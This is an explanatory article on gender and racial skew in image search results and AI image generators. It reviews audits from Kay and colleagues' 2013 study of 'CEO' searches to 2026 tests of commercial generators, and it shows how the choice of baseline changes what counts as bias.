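# Demographic bias in AI systems: why searches, image generators and hiring tools favour some groups

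## What does it mean to say that an AI system is biased?

Demographic bias in AI is a systematic tendency to unfairly favour people of some genders, ethnicities or ages over others. The subject covers image search, image generators, chatbots, job advertising, recommendations and software that ranks job applicants. The best-known case is the picture of a "CEO" (chief executive), which often shows a white man. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared Google's pictures of people at work with US labour statistics. Women were 11% of the people in the top 100 results for "CEO" but 27% of US chief executives, according to a summary by the University of Washington (2015), where two of the three authors worked. In a later University of Washington test, Google's results for "CEO" matched the current statistics,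 but its results for "CEO United States" showed fewer women.

A search engine indexes pages and pictures that already exist on the web and ranks them by how well they seem to match the words a user types. Every picture of a CEO in its results is therefore one that somebody put online. A recommender also ranks existing items, but it doesn't need a query. It selects the posts, products or job advertisements that a user seems likely to click on, based on what that user and similar users did before.

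An image generator makes a new picture from a written description, called a prompt. The prompt "a photo of a surgeon" specifies the occupation but not the surgeon's face, skin colour or age. Gupta and Brown (2026) explain in *Newer Is Not Fairer* that those details come from patterns the model picked up in training. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, produces a reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. An employer can use one to summarise or score a CV.

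Training data is the set of examples a developer uses to build such a model. Image generators learn from captioned pictures and language models from text, both taken largely from the web. Training gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its output comes closer to the examples. If most of the pictures with "CEO" in the caption show men, a model that imitates them well will mostly draw men, even if nobody writes a rule that a CEO is a man.

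### Skew depends on the baseline

Researchers usually look for bias with an audit, a systematic test that compares a system's outputs across groups. They give the system a neutral prompt, one that names no gender, ethnicity or age, and collect many results. Then people or software label each person's apparent gender or race. These labels record how somebody looks in a picture, which may differ from how a real person identifies, and some pictures contain few clues. Kay and colleagues had to drop firefighters from their study because their labellers reached a majority verdict on only 64% of the firefighter pictures. Most of the rest were dark silhouettes in uniform, which some labellers marked as male anyway.

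The labels yield a group's share of the output, such as 11% women. To interpret that share, we compare it with a baseline, which might be the group's share of the workforce, an equal split, or the group's share of the training data. Skew is the difference between the group's share of the output and the stated baseline. For the same images from the 2013 CEO search, it is correct to report a skew of 16 percentage points against the workforce (27 − 11) or 39 points against an equal split (50 − 11).

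The choice of benchmark can change which results look biased, as well as how large the skew is. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and compared them with both an equal split and the US workforce. Between 94% and 100% of the firefighters looked male, which is 44 to 50 points from an equal split but only about 2 to 8 points from the workforce, where 8% of firefighters are women. In the newest version, about 55% of the teachers looked female. That is close to an equal split, given a margin of error of about ten points, but 19 points below the workforce, where 74% of teachers are women.

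A comparison with the training data answers a different question again. When an output is more skewed than the data the system learned from, the system has amplified the skew, and something in the model or its training must be responsible. A gap between output and workforce can't show that by itself, since the web's pictures may have been just as far from the workforce to begin with. (Gupta and Brown do call their workforce comparison an "amplification gap", which is a looser use of the word.)

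### Which chief executives?

An auditor who has settled on "the share of women among real CEOs" still has to decide who counts as a CEO. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.8 million chief executives at work in 2025, and 33% of them were women. Fortune (2026), the business magazine that ranks US companies by revenue, found a record 55 women among the heads of the 500 largest, or 11%. Those 500 posts amount to fewer than three in every ten thousand US chief executives, but the people who hold them probably make up a much larger share of the CEOs whom newspapers photograph.

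The share of chief executives who are women is lower still in Europe and South Korea. Women run 8.6% of the 500 largest companies based in Europe, and those companies bring in 8.0% of the list's revenue, so they are somewhat smaller on average than the ones men run (Hinchliffe, 2026, *Female CEOs run 8.6% of companies on the Fortune 500 Europe*). In South Korea, 47 of the 1,412 chief executives of the country's 1,000 largest companies are women, or 3.3% (Kwon, 2026, *1000대 기업 여성 CEO 3.3% 그쳐…66%는 오너家*).

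Two sources can also give different figures for what sounds like the same group. Data USA's *Chief executives & legislators*, a page on a public statistics site, puts women at 29.6% in 2024. Its category includes legislators, but the Bureau counts only about 18,000 of them nationwide, too few to explain the lower figure. Most of the difference must come from the year and the method of counting.

Suppose an image search today returned 11% women for "CEO", as Google's did in 2013. How skewed those results were would depend on the baseline they were compared with.

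| Baseline | Women's share | Skew of a result with 11% women | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal split | 50% | 39 points too few | None needed |
| All US workers, 2025 | 47.1% | 36.1 points too few | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| US chief executives, 2025 | 33.0% | 22 points too few | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| US chief executives and legislators, 2024 | 29.6% | 18.6 points too few | Data USA |
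| Fortune 500, 2026 | 11% | None | Fortune |
| Fortune 500 Europe, 2026 | 8.6% | 2.4 points too many | Hinchliffe |
| Global 500, 2026 | 6.8% | 4.2 points too many | Hinchliffe |
| South Korea's 1,000 largest companies, 2026 | 3.3% | 7.7 points too many | Kwon |

So a careful auditor could say that this search shows far too few women, about the right share, or too many. The Bureau's figure is suited to measuring who does the job, and Fortune's to measuring who runs well-known companies. Kay and colleagues use the Bureau's figure, as do Gupta and Brown. That is a reasonable choice, but for this occupation it makes the shortfall of women look larger.

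On ethnicity the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives these shares for 2025:

| Group | Share of US chief executives | Share of all US workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 85.3% | 75.7% |
| Black | 5.6% | 12.7% |
| Asian | 7.0% | 7.5% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 8.4% | 20.0% |

The rows add up to more than 100% because Hispanic people can be of any race and so appear twice. The Bureau's row for chief executives doesn't give the share who are white men, but if 67% are men and 85.3% are white, that share must be between 52% and 67%. A set of pictures in which nearly everyone is a white man therefore shows a much higher share of white men than there is among US chief executives as a whole.

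Large companies again differ from the occupation as a whole. In June 2026, a record 11 Fortune 500 companies had Black chief executives, about 2% of the total, according to *Meet the 11 Black Fortune 500 CEOs leading companies* (Harris, 2026). Two of the 11 were women. *From Dow to JPMorgan, these are the most important female exec moves* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reported in July that Karen S. Carter had taken over at Dow, becoming the third Black woman in the group. The count is so small that a single appointment changes it noticeably.

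Job titles other than "CEO" are ambiguous too. Gupta and Brown needed a baseline for "cleaner", but US statistics split cleaners into janitors, about 29% of whom are women, and maids and housekeepers, about 89% of whom are. They used a weighted average of 46% and warned readers to treat it with caution. Only 8% to 20% of the generated cleaners looked female, so women are underrepresented by any of the three figures, but the gap could be as small as 9 percentage points or as large as 81. "Scientist" is also ambiguous, since women are roughly 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists, and the prompt doesn't specify which is meant.

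### Who appears, and how

Under-representation means that a group appears less often in the output than in the baseline. Stereotype exaggeration means that the majority group, whichever it is, appears more often in the output than in the baseline. If 75% of the people in an occupation are men and 85% of the pictures show men, the pictures exaggerate the stereotype and under-represent women. If both figures referred to women, the pictures would exaggerate the stereotype equally, but men would be under-represented.

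A shortage of women in image results for a single occupation, such as CEO, could come from exaggerating the occupation's male majority or from under-representing women in general, so telling the two apart requires comparing many occupations. Kay and colleagues compared 45 and found slight signs of both effects, though the statistical evidence for exaggeration was weaker. An evenly split occupation has no majority to exaggerate, and for such occupations their model predicted about 45% women in the pictures, a modest under-representation. The two effects add up in occupations where men are the majority and roughly cancel where women are, which is why a search for nurses can look accurate while the same search engine gets CEOs wrong. These are averages, and individual occupations differ from them. For example, women made up half of telemarketers in the labour statistics but 64% in the pictures.

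A set of pictures can also show groups in the right proportions and still portray them differently. Cynthia Matuszek, who co-wrote the study, told the University of Washington that many top pictures of women as construction workers were "models in skimpy little costumes with a hard hat". To see how general this was, the researchers took up to eight pictures of men and eight of women for each occupation and asked people to rate them on adjectives such as "competent" and "inappropriate". People rated pictures that matched an occupation's majority gender as more professional, competent and trustworthy, and less inappropriate.

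Kay and colleagues leave two explanations open. The pictures of the minority gender may have been worse, as those of construction workers plainly were, or the raters may have marked down good pictures because the person's gender wasn't what they expected. The ratings alone aren't enough to show which is right, and only the first would be a fault in the search results.

### When a skew is a bias

A skew is a measurement, and calling it a bias adds a judgement that it is unfair. *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), a paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum that Kay and colleagues draw on, defines bias using both parts. Under its definition, a computer system is biased if it discriminates against some people in favour of others both systematically and unfairly. Discrimination is unfair if it denies someone an opportunity or a good, or gives them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or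 inappropriate grounds. A random fault that loses one woman's job application is unfair to her but isn't systematic. A picture search that shows 92% men for an occupation in which 92% of workers are men is systematically lopsided, but whether it is unfair depends on what such a search ought to match, which is a question about values, not measurement.

The definition fits some systems more easily than others. If hiring software ranks a woman below an equally qualified man because she is a woman, she may lose an interview. If a recommender never shows her the job advertisement, she can't apply. Both harms deny an opportunity to particular people, even when those people never find out. There is much less argument about baselines here, because it is fairly clear that the natural comparison is with the system's treatment of an equally qualified person from another group.

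If a picture of a male CEO does harm, it does so through portrayal, by affecting what people believe about a group or about themselves, and not by taking a job from anyone. Kay and colleagues take the argument for this from older research on television and stereotypes. Leaving a group out can suggest that its members are "unimportant, inconsequential, and powerless", and what people believe about their own abilities can influence which careers they try for. The argument is plausible, but it has several steps, and each needs its own evidence.

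One result can also cause both kinds of harm. Kay and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, which found that web searches for first names common among Black Americans brought up more advertisements suggesting an arrest record than searches for names common among white Americans. Such an advertisement portrays a group badly to everyone who sees it, and an employer who sees it while checking an applicant may reject that person because of it.

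Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted biases by where they come from. One kind, pre-existing bias, comes from society or from the people who build a system. For example, an image search that indexes the web accurately will reproduce any imbalance that photographers and their clients put there. Kay and colleagues point out that this can happen even when neither the designers nor the algorithm favours anyone.

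Technical bias comes from the limits of a system's hardware or software. Suppose a phone screen has room for six pictures of CEOs, and the ranking program scores the typical picture of a man very slightly higher than the typical picture of a woman. Even that small difference can give all six places to men, because the screen shows only the highest-scoring pictures.

Emergent bias appears only in use, once the users or the world no longer match what the designers assumed. Imagine a search engine whose designers, in 2012, fixed the share of women among its CEO pictures at 27%, the figure in that year's labour statistics. The 2025 figure is 33%, so the search engine would now under-represent women by about six points, even though its code hadn't changed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that its 2025 averages aren't strictly comparable with other years because a government shutdown stopped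 data collection in October, but one missing month is unlikely to account for the difference.

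## Do image searches still show mostly men for "CEO"?

It depends on the wording. Google's image results for "CEO" were 11% women in July 2013. By early 2022, that share had risen to match labour statistics, but adding "United States" to the query returned almost only men. Published repeats of this test since then are hard to find.

### The 2013 search

Kay and colleagues studied 96 occupations, including CEO. They started with the job categories in the US labour statistics and removed those with no obvious search term, such as "miscellaneous media and communication workers", and those with gendered names, such as tailor and seamstress. Between 26 and 29 July 2013 they downloaded Google's top 100 pictures for each occupation, and three online workers labelled every picture.

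More than half of the 96 occupations then dropped out. Searches for "dishwasher" mostly returned machines, and "baker" returned many people whose surname was Baker. Pictures for "hairdresser" tended to include the client, so it was unclear which gender label belonged to the hairdresser. The distribution of women's shares across the 45 remaining occupations was similar to that across all 535 in the statistics, which suggests that the filtering didn't skew the results.

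The University of Washington reported in 2015 that women made up 25% of the people pictured in image results for authors but 56% of the profession, a larger gap than for CEOs. But for nearly half of the occupations, including engineers, pharmacists and nurse practitioners, women's share of the pictures was within five percentage points of their share of the workforce. Matthew Kay told the university that he was "surprised at how good the image search results were". An occupation split evenly between men and women would show an estimated 45% or so women in the pictures, with a fairly wide margin of 39% to 48%.

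Later accounts sometimes leave out the comparison with the workforce. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of image generators, cites Kay and colleagues among others for the finding that searches such as "doctor" or "engineer" skew heavily male. The results for "engineer" did skew that way compared with an equal split, but not compared with the workforce, because very few engineers were women in either the pictures or the employment statistics.

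Kay and colleagues tested whether image searches exaggerate stereotypes by fitting two curves to the 45 occupations. One represented pictures that follow the workforce apart from a general tilt towards one gender. The other was S-shaped, the pattern that exaggeration would produce, and fitted a little better (p = 0.06). If the two curves were really equally good, chance would still produce an advantage that large about 6% of the time.

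### What viewers preferred, and what they learned

The researchers had found that people rated pictures as more professional when the person shown matched the occupation's majority gender. They then tested whether viewers would also choose such pictures. They re-ranked real search results to make pages of eight pictures. Some pages showed only men or only women, some were evenly split, and others copied or reversed the gender proportions in Google's results or in the workforce. Each participant saw one page per occupation, picked a photo for an imaginary business presentation, and rated the page from 1 to 5.

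Participants were more likely to pick a photo of someone whose gender matched the occupation's majority, even after the researchers accounted for how competent, professional or weird each photo looked. They also rated pages higher when they showed more men for mostly male occupations or more women for mostly female ones. Neither gender had an advantage overall, and the participants' own gender made no detectable difference. If a search engine learns its ranking from clicks, this preference could push its results further towards the stereotype, though the experiment didn't test that.

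In the last of the four studies, participants guessed what percentage of workers in an occupation were women. Two weeks later they looked at an artificial page for the same occupation and guessed again. Their first guesses were good, with the real proportions accounting for about 72% of the variation in them. The page then had a small effect, which most summaries give as "7%". That number is easy to misread as a shift of seven percentage points. It is actually a weight in this equation, where everything is a percentage:

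second guess = 7.4 + 0.80 × first guess + 0.07 × women's share of the page

Replacing a page of eight men with a page of eight women would therefore raise the average guess by seven points, and correcting Google's CEO results from 11% to 27% women would raise it by about one. Participants guessed immediately after seeing the pictures, so the study doesn't show how long the change lasts. Based on research on television, Kay and colleagues suggest that seeing such pictures for years might have a larger effect.

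### Five years later, still one in ten

The next large audit, Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches*, covered 105 occupations and more than 10,000 pictures from the summer of 2018. Pew's researchers used machine vision instead of human labellers. They retrained an existing image-recognition model on four-fifths of a set of 26,981 faces that people had already labelled as male or female, and tested it on the rest. The model labelled 95% of the test faces correctly, and 88% of a sample of real search pictures.

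Women were 10% of the people in the image results for "chief executive", compared with 28% of US chief executives in 2017. Little seems to have changed in five years, although Kay and colleagues published their findings during that time. Pew's figure is for "chief executive", not "CEO", and the two wordings can give different results. Pew also noted that women ran 4.8% of Fortune 500 companies at the time, about half their share of the pictures.

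Across all 105 occupations, women were 40% of the people in the pictures and 46% of the workers. The pictures showed too few women for 57% of the occupations and too many for 42%, and they matched the workforce exactly for pharmacists. The gap for chief executives was 18 points, which was large but not extreme, since the ten worst occupations averaged 33 points. Women's share of the pictures was within five points of their share of the workforce for only 16% of occupations, compared with nearly half in 2013. Pew used a different list of occupations and a different way of labelling faces from the 2013 study, and either could account for the change, so it doesn't show that Google got worse.

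Pew's results on stereotypes go in the opposite direction from Kay's. In the workforce, 38% of the occupations were at least 80% men or at least 80% women, but only 21% of the search results were that lopsided. Women were 2% of plumbers but 9% of the people in the pictures of plumbers, and 6% of truck drivers but 15% in the pictures. Some of these extra women may be men whom the software mislabelled, because any errors on an all-male page will add women to the count. Still, these results show no sign that image searches generally exaggerate the majority in a job. They did so for chief executives and for general managers, who were 34% women in the workforce and 15% in the pictures, but not for plumbers or truck drivers.

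Pew also found that the first woman appeared in position 3.7 on average, and the first man in position 2.0. Part of that difference arises because the fewer women there are in a set of results, the further down the first one usually appears. But that can't fully explain the results for "head cook", which slightly overrepresented women yet showed the first one in fifth place.

A separate Pew analysis of 18 countries used translated job titles and about 30,000 pictures. CEO, clergy and professor had the lowest average shares of women. In searches for "CEO", the first woman appeared at about position 16 and the first man at about position 2. Pew had no matching workforce figures for most of these countries, so it couldn't say whether the pictures underrepresented women in these jobs. In languages with gendered job titles, the researchers searched for the masculine form where that was the usual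 generic term, such as "cocinero" for a cook in Spanish. Many people would search this way, but it may have brought up more men.

### Adding race

Kay and colleagues and Pew had counted only gender. Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *An Image of Society*, compared both gender and race in Google's image results with the US workforce of 2020. For an occupation in which 50% of workers were women, about 42% of the people pictured were women. For one in which 22% of workers were people of colour, the same share as in the whole workforce, the figure in the pictures was 16%.

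Which group was more underrepresented depends on the measure. Women were eight percentage points short and people of colour six, but the images showed 16% fewer women than expected and 27% fewer people of colour.

Metaxa and colleagues also compared their gender figures with Kay's and found little improvement. Their 42% is well within the margin of error of Kay's slightly better 45%, so the two figures are best read as showing no detectable change over about seven years.

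Their second study showed viewers pages with different proportions of women and people of colour. According to Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions in Pixels*, the mix affected how interested people were in an occupation, how inclusive they thought it was, and whether they expected to feel valued in it. In *Danaë Metaxa* (2021), an interview published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Metaxa added that women and people of colour were more likely to feel alienated when people like them were missing. This differs from the effect that Kay and colleagues measured, because a woman who knows that a third of chief executives are women may still feel unwelcome when she sees a page of men.

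### "CEO United States"

Feng and Shah reported in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* (2022) that Google and Bing returned a more balanced mix of men and women for "CEO" than before. But when they added a country, their published screenshots showed almost all men for "CEO United States" on both search engines, and only men for "CEO UK".

Feng and Shah write that the CEO query had "been fixed for a long time", and that Google shifted its results after Kay's paper drew attention. Pew's 2018 figure of 10% for "chief executive" makes the timing doubtful. Unless searches for "CEO" already gave very different results that year, the improvement came at least three years after the paper.

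To see how widespread the problem was, the two researchers took ten occupations from Kay's list, including nurse, cook, engineer and truck driver. They searched for each with and without "United States" on Google and on three search engines from other countries: Baidu from China, Naver from South Korea and Yandex from Russia. They collected up to 200 pictures per search, more than 18,000 in total. Amazon's face-analysis software labelled the people wherever it found faces in at least half of the pictures, and human workers labelled the rest.

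Adding the country to the search changed the share of women on all four search engines. The differences were clearest among the first 50 pictures and sometimes disappeared further down the results. Even "CEO" and "chief executive officer" returned different shares of women, especially with "United States" added.

Feng and Shah gave each set of results a single score for how far it was from the labour statistics. For the first *k* pictures, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions:

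D = Σ T × log(T / P)

T is a gender's real share of the occupation, P is its share of the first *k* pictures, and the sum runs over both genders. D is zero when T and P match. The final score is the average of D over every value of *k*, from the first picture alone to the full list. The first picture counts in every one of those calculations and the last picture in only one, so the score depends mostly on the top of the page.

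With "United States" added, Google scored 0.189 for software developers, 0.172 for CEOs and 0.149 for cooks, but only 0.040 for engineers. Even a simulated list with exactly the right number of women, evenly mixed, scored 0.066, because the first few pictures can't match any proportion very closely. The results for engineers, police officers (0.049) and truck drivers (0.056) were therefore about as good as could be expected, while the CEO results were among the worst of the ten.

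| Time of search | Query | Women in Google's pictures | Women in the job | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2013 | CEO | 11% | 27% | Kay and colleagues |
| July to September 2018 | Chief executive | 10% | 28% | Pew Research Center |
| By February 2022 | CEO | Close to the labour statistics | Not stated | Feng and Shah |
| By February 2022 | CEO United States | Almost none in the published screenshot | Not stated | Feng and Shah |

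### Did Google fix one query by hand?

Shah told the University of Washington in 2022 that search companies seemed to be playing "whack-a-mole", dealing with one complaint at a time. The test shows that good results for a famous query don't reliably indicate good results for others. Someone who had repeated only the "CEO" search in 2022 would have reported that the problem was gone. An audit of a repair therefore needs queries that nobody has complained about, or at least new wordings of the old ones. Feng and Shah also proposed three ways to re-rank results for any query, so that a search engine wouldn't need to wait for complaints.

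It is much harder to show what caused Google's results to change. The university says Google has claimed to have fixed the problem, but outsiders can see only the queries and the results. Google may have adjusted the results for "CEO" specifically, or it may have made a broader change that works better on short, common queries than on longer ones.

Or the web itself may have changed. In 2014 the picture agency Getty Images and Lean In, Sheryl Sandberg's foundation, launched a collection of stock photos meant to portray working women more favourably. If websites used such photos to illustrate articles about CEOs in general, the photos would rise in a search for "CEO" but not necessarily in one for "CEO United States". Kay and colleagues said they couldn't separate the supply of pictures from Google's ranking of them, and neither does Feng and Shah's design.

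Adding "United States" to the search may also bring up more photos of the actual heads of large American companies, few of whom are women. Nearly all-male results would then be roughly accurate for that group, but they would still greatly understate the share of women among chief executives in general. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would be easy to check how many of the pictures show real, named executives.

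Adding "United States" also changed the results on Baidu, Naver and Yandex, although Feng and Shah name only Google and Bing as having fixed the CEO query. If extra words can change the results on search engines that made no fix, the change on Google isn't strong evidence that Google made one. A manual fix is still a reasonable guess, since "CEO" was the query with the worst publicity, but the audit can't confirm it.

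Past search results can be checked only if somebody saved them at the time, as Kay, Pew, and Feng and Shah did. *Auditing bias and representation in sociotechnical systems*, a Stanford dissertation, explains that these systems change constantly, often without announcement, and leave no record of what users saw.

### Searches since 2022

More recent audits of image search have mostly used queries other than "CEO". They also count pictures in ordinary image results, so they can't be used to judge the AI-written answers that search engines now place above links.

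In the newest of these studies, *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women’s Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026) ran Google image searches for politicians in the parliaments of 56 countries in August 2023. They used a VPN to make each search appear to come from the country concerned. They searched in the country's main language for the name of each chamber plus the word "person", as in "senate person". The word "politician" would have forced them to choose a masculine or feminine form in many languages, the same problem Pew had with its job titles.

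Women made up about 29% of the people in the pictures for lower or single chambers and 28% for upper chambers, a few points above their average share of the actual seats. A second audit, with about 152,000 pictures from 11 countries, also supported the conclusion that Google's results on average reflect the makeup of parliaments and don't make them look more male. This fits the idea that a search which returns real office-holders will roughly follow who holds the office. The audits don't establish that the same is true of chief executives, because a parliament has a fixed list of members, while a search for "CEO" can return any photo of a person in a suit.

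Searches for individual candidates gave less even results. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025) covers the run-up to the 2023 Swiss federal elections, when women were about 39% of the people in Google's pictures. Women appeared as often as men only when the user searched for women candidates. Another audit over many countries, *Invisible in Search?* (2025), collected 4,381 pictures from 35 locations for "Holocaust victim" and its plural, partly to test whether the share of women varies with a country's present-day gender equality. This audit and the parliamentary one cover a much wider geographic area than Feng and Shah's, but neither can update the CEO figures.

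All of these researchers chose the queries themselves. Gleason and colleagues wanted to know what people really search for, so they recorded 54,070 different image queries from 643 US residents in 2020 and ran them again on Google and Bing in August 2022. Just under 3% of the queries (1,481) were open-ended searches for people, without a name or a word such as "women" that would determine who appeared. More than 30% of those were about fashion. Searches for an occupation can only be part of the remainder, so people seldom make the kind of search that researchers have audited the longest.

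Online workers labelled the people in the top 15 Google and Bing image results for a sample of 220 open-ended queries. On both search engines, slightly more of the people looked like women than men, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Skin tone was much less balanced. About two thirds of the people in Google's results fell in the three lightest steps of a ten-step scale, and Bing's results were slightly lighter still. Gleason and colleagues had no population figures for this scale, so they compared the average with the scale's midpoint, and we can't tell from this how far the pictures differ from the US population. The labellers also agreed less about skin tone than about gender.

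Users sometimes made up for this themselves. When people refined a search, they were more likely to add a word for gender or race, such as by changing "fall outfits" to "fall outfits for black women". Black participants were about nine percentage points more likely than others to include the word "Black" in a search for people.

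## Whom do image generators draw when the prompt does not say?

Image generators usually draw someone who looks white and, for most occupations, a man. But when a prompt asks only for "a person", some of the same generators mostly draw women.

### The first audits

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023) tested Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*. In their Stable Diffusion pictures, every flight attendant looked female, while software developers and chefs were disproportionately male, as Wan and Chang (2024) recount in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*.

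Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, compared several generators on about 150 occupations and found that they drew mostly men and mostly white people. DALL-E 2 drew a white man about 97% of the time for jobs such as "CEO" and "director". White men are at most 67% of US chief executives, so even compared with the actual workforce, DALL-E 2 overrepresented them by at least 30 percentage points. These generators have since had several successors, for which the results are less uniform.

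### Male by default or male by stereotype?

As in image search, image generators can show too few women because of exaggerated stereotypes or a male default, which adds men to every occupation. Pictures of nurses can distinguish the two causes, since exaggerated stereotypes would add women and a male default would add men.

Gupta and Brown tested four versions of Stable Diffusion, dating from 2022 to 2024, on ten traditionally male and ten traditionally female occupations. Of the 8,000 pictures, 76.4% showed someone who looked male. Men's average share of the US workforce across the 20 occupations is almost exactly 50%, so a generator that matched the workforce would have drawn men about half the time.

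| | Men, all 20 occupations | Men, ten traditionally female occupations | Average distance from an equal split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US workforce | 50% | 19% | 31.0 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77% | 60% | 28.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77% | 59% | 31.5 points |
| SDXL | 81% | 66% | 32.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70% | 45% | 29.1 points |

(The workforce row, and the middle column for the two oldest versions, follow from averages in the paper.)

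The three older versions had a strong male default. Between 76% and 83% of the teachers they drew looked male, as did 71% to 80% of the social workers, although most real teachers and social workers are women. Across all four versions, 52% to 70% of hair stylists looked male, while 8% of real hair stylists are men. Stereotypes can't explain the result for hair stylists, because the stereotypical hair stylist is a woman.

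Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew fewer men than the others, but almost all of the drop came from traditionally female occupations. Traditionally male occupations stayed about 95% male, compared with 80% in the workforce, and pilots went from 80–88% male in the earlier versions to 98%. The last column of the table shows the newest version no closer to an equal split than the oldest because it measures only the size of the imbalance, so 80% male teachers count the same as 80% female teachers. The male default had weakened, and the remaining bias looked more like an ordinary occupational stereotype.

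*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared generated images of people in 75 professions with global labour data and found that the share of men in male-typed professions was about 8 percentage points higher in the images. In female-typed professions, the images were statistically indistinguishable from the workforce. Kay and colleagues had earlier found signs of the same pattern in image search.

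*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared pictures from five generators with German employment statistics and found no general exaggeration of workforce imbalances. For technical jobs, four of the five drew a smaller share of men than the statistics show. The researchers could match their 151 occupations only roughly to the German job categories, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of one occupation at a time. Still, it suggests that the choice of baseline matters as much here as it does for CEOs.

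The baseline also matters for race. Software labelled 59% of the people in Gupta and Brown's pictures as white, and they conclude that no version was substantially diverse. But the Middle Eastern people and many of the Hispanic people whom the software labelled separately would count as white in US statistics, which put the white share of workers at 75.7%. Adding both groups raises the white share of the pictures to 74%. Black people were 9.7% of the pictures and 12.7% of US workers. These comparisons are rough, since the 20 occupations aren't a sample of all jobs, but they don't show that these older, freely downloadable models greatly over-represent white people.

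### "A person"

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Roberto Balestri tested two commercial image generators with prompts that named no occupation. The generators were Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, also called Nano Banana, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available in late January 2026. Each drew 400 pictures for each of four prompts that most people would treat as interchangeable.

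| Prompt (plus "photorealistic") | Men, OpenAI | Men, Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

Google's generator drew women 93.7% of the time, while OpenAI's drew men 70.6% of the time. Averaging the two would give 61.5% women and hide how strongly they skew in opposite directions. OpenAI's results also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Changing "a human being" to "someone" shifted its pictures from almost all men to mostly women.

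The two generators' results were much closer on race. About 96% of Google's people and 97% of OpenAI's looked white. The software found no Black or Asian people in Google's 1,600 pictures, and 38 Black and 6 Asian people in OpenAI's 1,600. If the pictures had matched the US workforce, about 200 in each set would have shown a Black person. A prompt for "a human being" doesn't mention the United States, and white people would be even more overrepresented compared with the world's population, which is much less white.

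The people pictured were also young, with an estimated average age of about 27 for Google and 32 for OpenAI. Measured skin tone was somewhat darker in Google's pictures, which mostly showed women, than in OpenAI's, but Balestri warns that blush and warm lighting may account for part of the difference.

For *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) asked three image generators for a "color portrait photograph" in March and April 2025, and 73.4% of the people shown were women. The researchers had expected a prompt for "a person" to produce mostly men.

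| Women in portraits of | DALL-E 3 | SDXL | Midjourney 6.1 | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a person | 48.4% | 87.5% | 84.4% | 73.4% |
| a warm person | 45.3% | 81.3% | 87.5% | 71.4% |
| a competent person | 28.1% | 0% | 42.2% | 23.4% |

"Warm" made no detectable difference, but "competent" reversed the result. SDXL went from drawing women in 56 of 64 pictures to drawing none. Each figure for a single generator is based on only 64 pictures, but a change this large can't plausibly be chance.

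SDXL is also the version that drew the most men in Gupta and Brown's test, at 81%. Midjourney shows a similar contrast. In a test reported in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew 67 occupations twice each with no gender in the prompt, and 73.9% of the pictures showed men. These two generators seem to default to men when the prompt mentions a job or competence, so a male default in pictures of workers doesn't mean that the model draws people in general as men. The word "portrait" may also have contributed to this contrast, if the portraits in the training data show mostly women, but none of these studies tested that.

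The way a prompt refers to a job also affects whom the generator draws. Midjourney drew men in 82.1% of the pictures when the prompt named the occupation, and in 65.7% when it described the work instead. Klassert and colleagues found the same tendency in all five generators they tested. "A person who manages finances for others as a profession" gave more balanced results than "an accountant", though men and women were still not drawn equally often. Perhaps much of the association with gender comes from the job title itself. But pictures also match a description less closely than they match a title, so some of the change may come from the generator drawing a less specific person.

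Weinmann and colleagues also compared how the generators portrayed men and women when the prompt specified a gender. Women's faces filled less of the frame than men's, their heads tilted further (7.7 degrees on average, compared with 5.6 for men), and they smiled more broadly. These differences varied a lot by generator. Midjourney's images had no detectable gender difference in head tilt, and only two of the 256 people it drew smiled.

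### Why do audits of the same generator disagree?

Several of these audits tested DALL-E 3, the successor to DALL-E 2, and their results conflict. Weinmann and colleagues found a nearly equal split between men and women for "a person", and Klassert and colleagues found one across 151 occupations. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's generator favoured women. But *The Digital Mirror* (2025) found hardly any women in the generator's pictures of workers. Women appeared in fewer than half of the pictures even for occupations that are more than 90% women in Finland, and in only 3.2% of the pictures for occupations with a balanced workforce.

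Ideogram, a less well-known generator in the same Finnish comparison, matched the workforce closely. Women made up 98% of its pictures for the most female-dominated occupations, 48% for the balanced ones and 8% for the most male-dominated ones. An image generator can therefore draw people at work without a skew towards men.

These audits used different occupations and prompts, and they also accessed DALL-E 3 in different ways. Weinmann and colleagues used the version built into Microsoft Bing, while *Evaluating and comparing gender bias* used OpenAI's programming interface. Klassert and colleagues note that DALL-E 3 automatically rewrites a user's prompt before drawing. If the rewritten prompt says "a woman in her forties", the picture is weak evidence of what the underlying model would have drawn from the original. A company can also change the rewriting without changing the model's name.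 An audit of a commercial generator therefore tests the whole service at one moment, and two careful audits can disagree without either being wrong.

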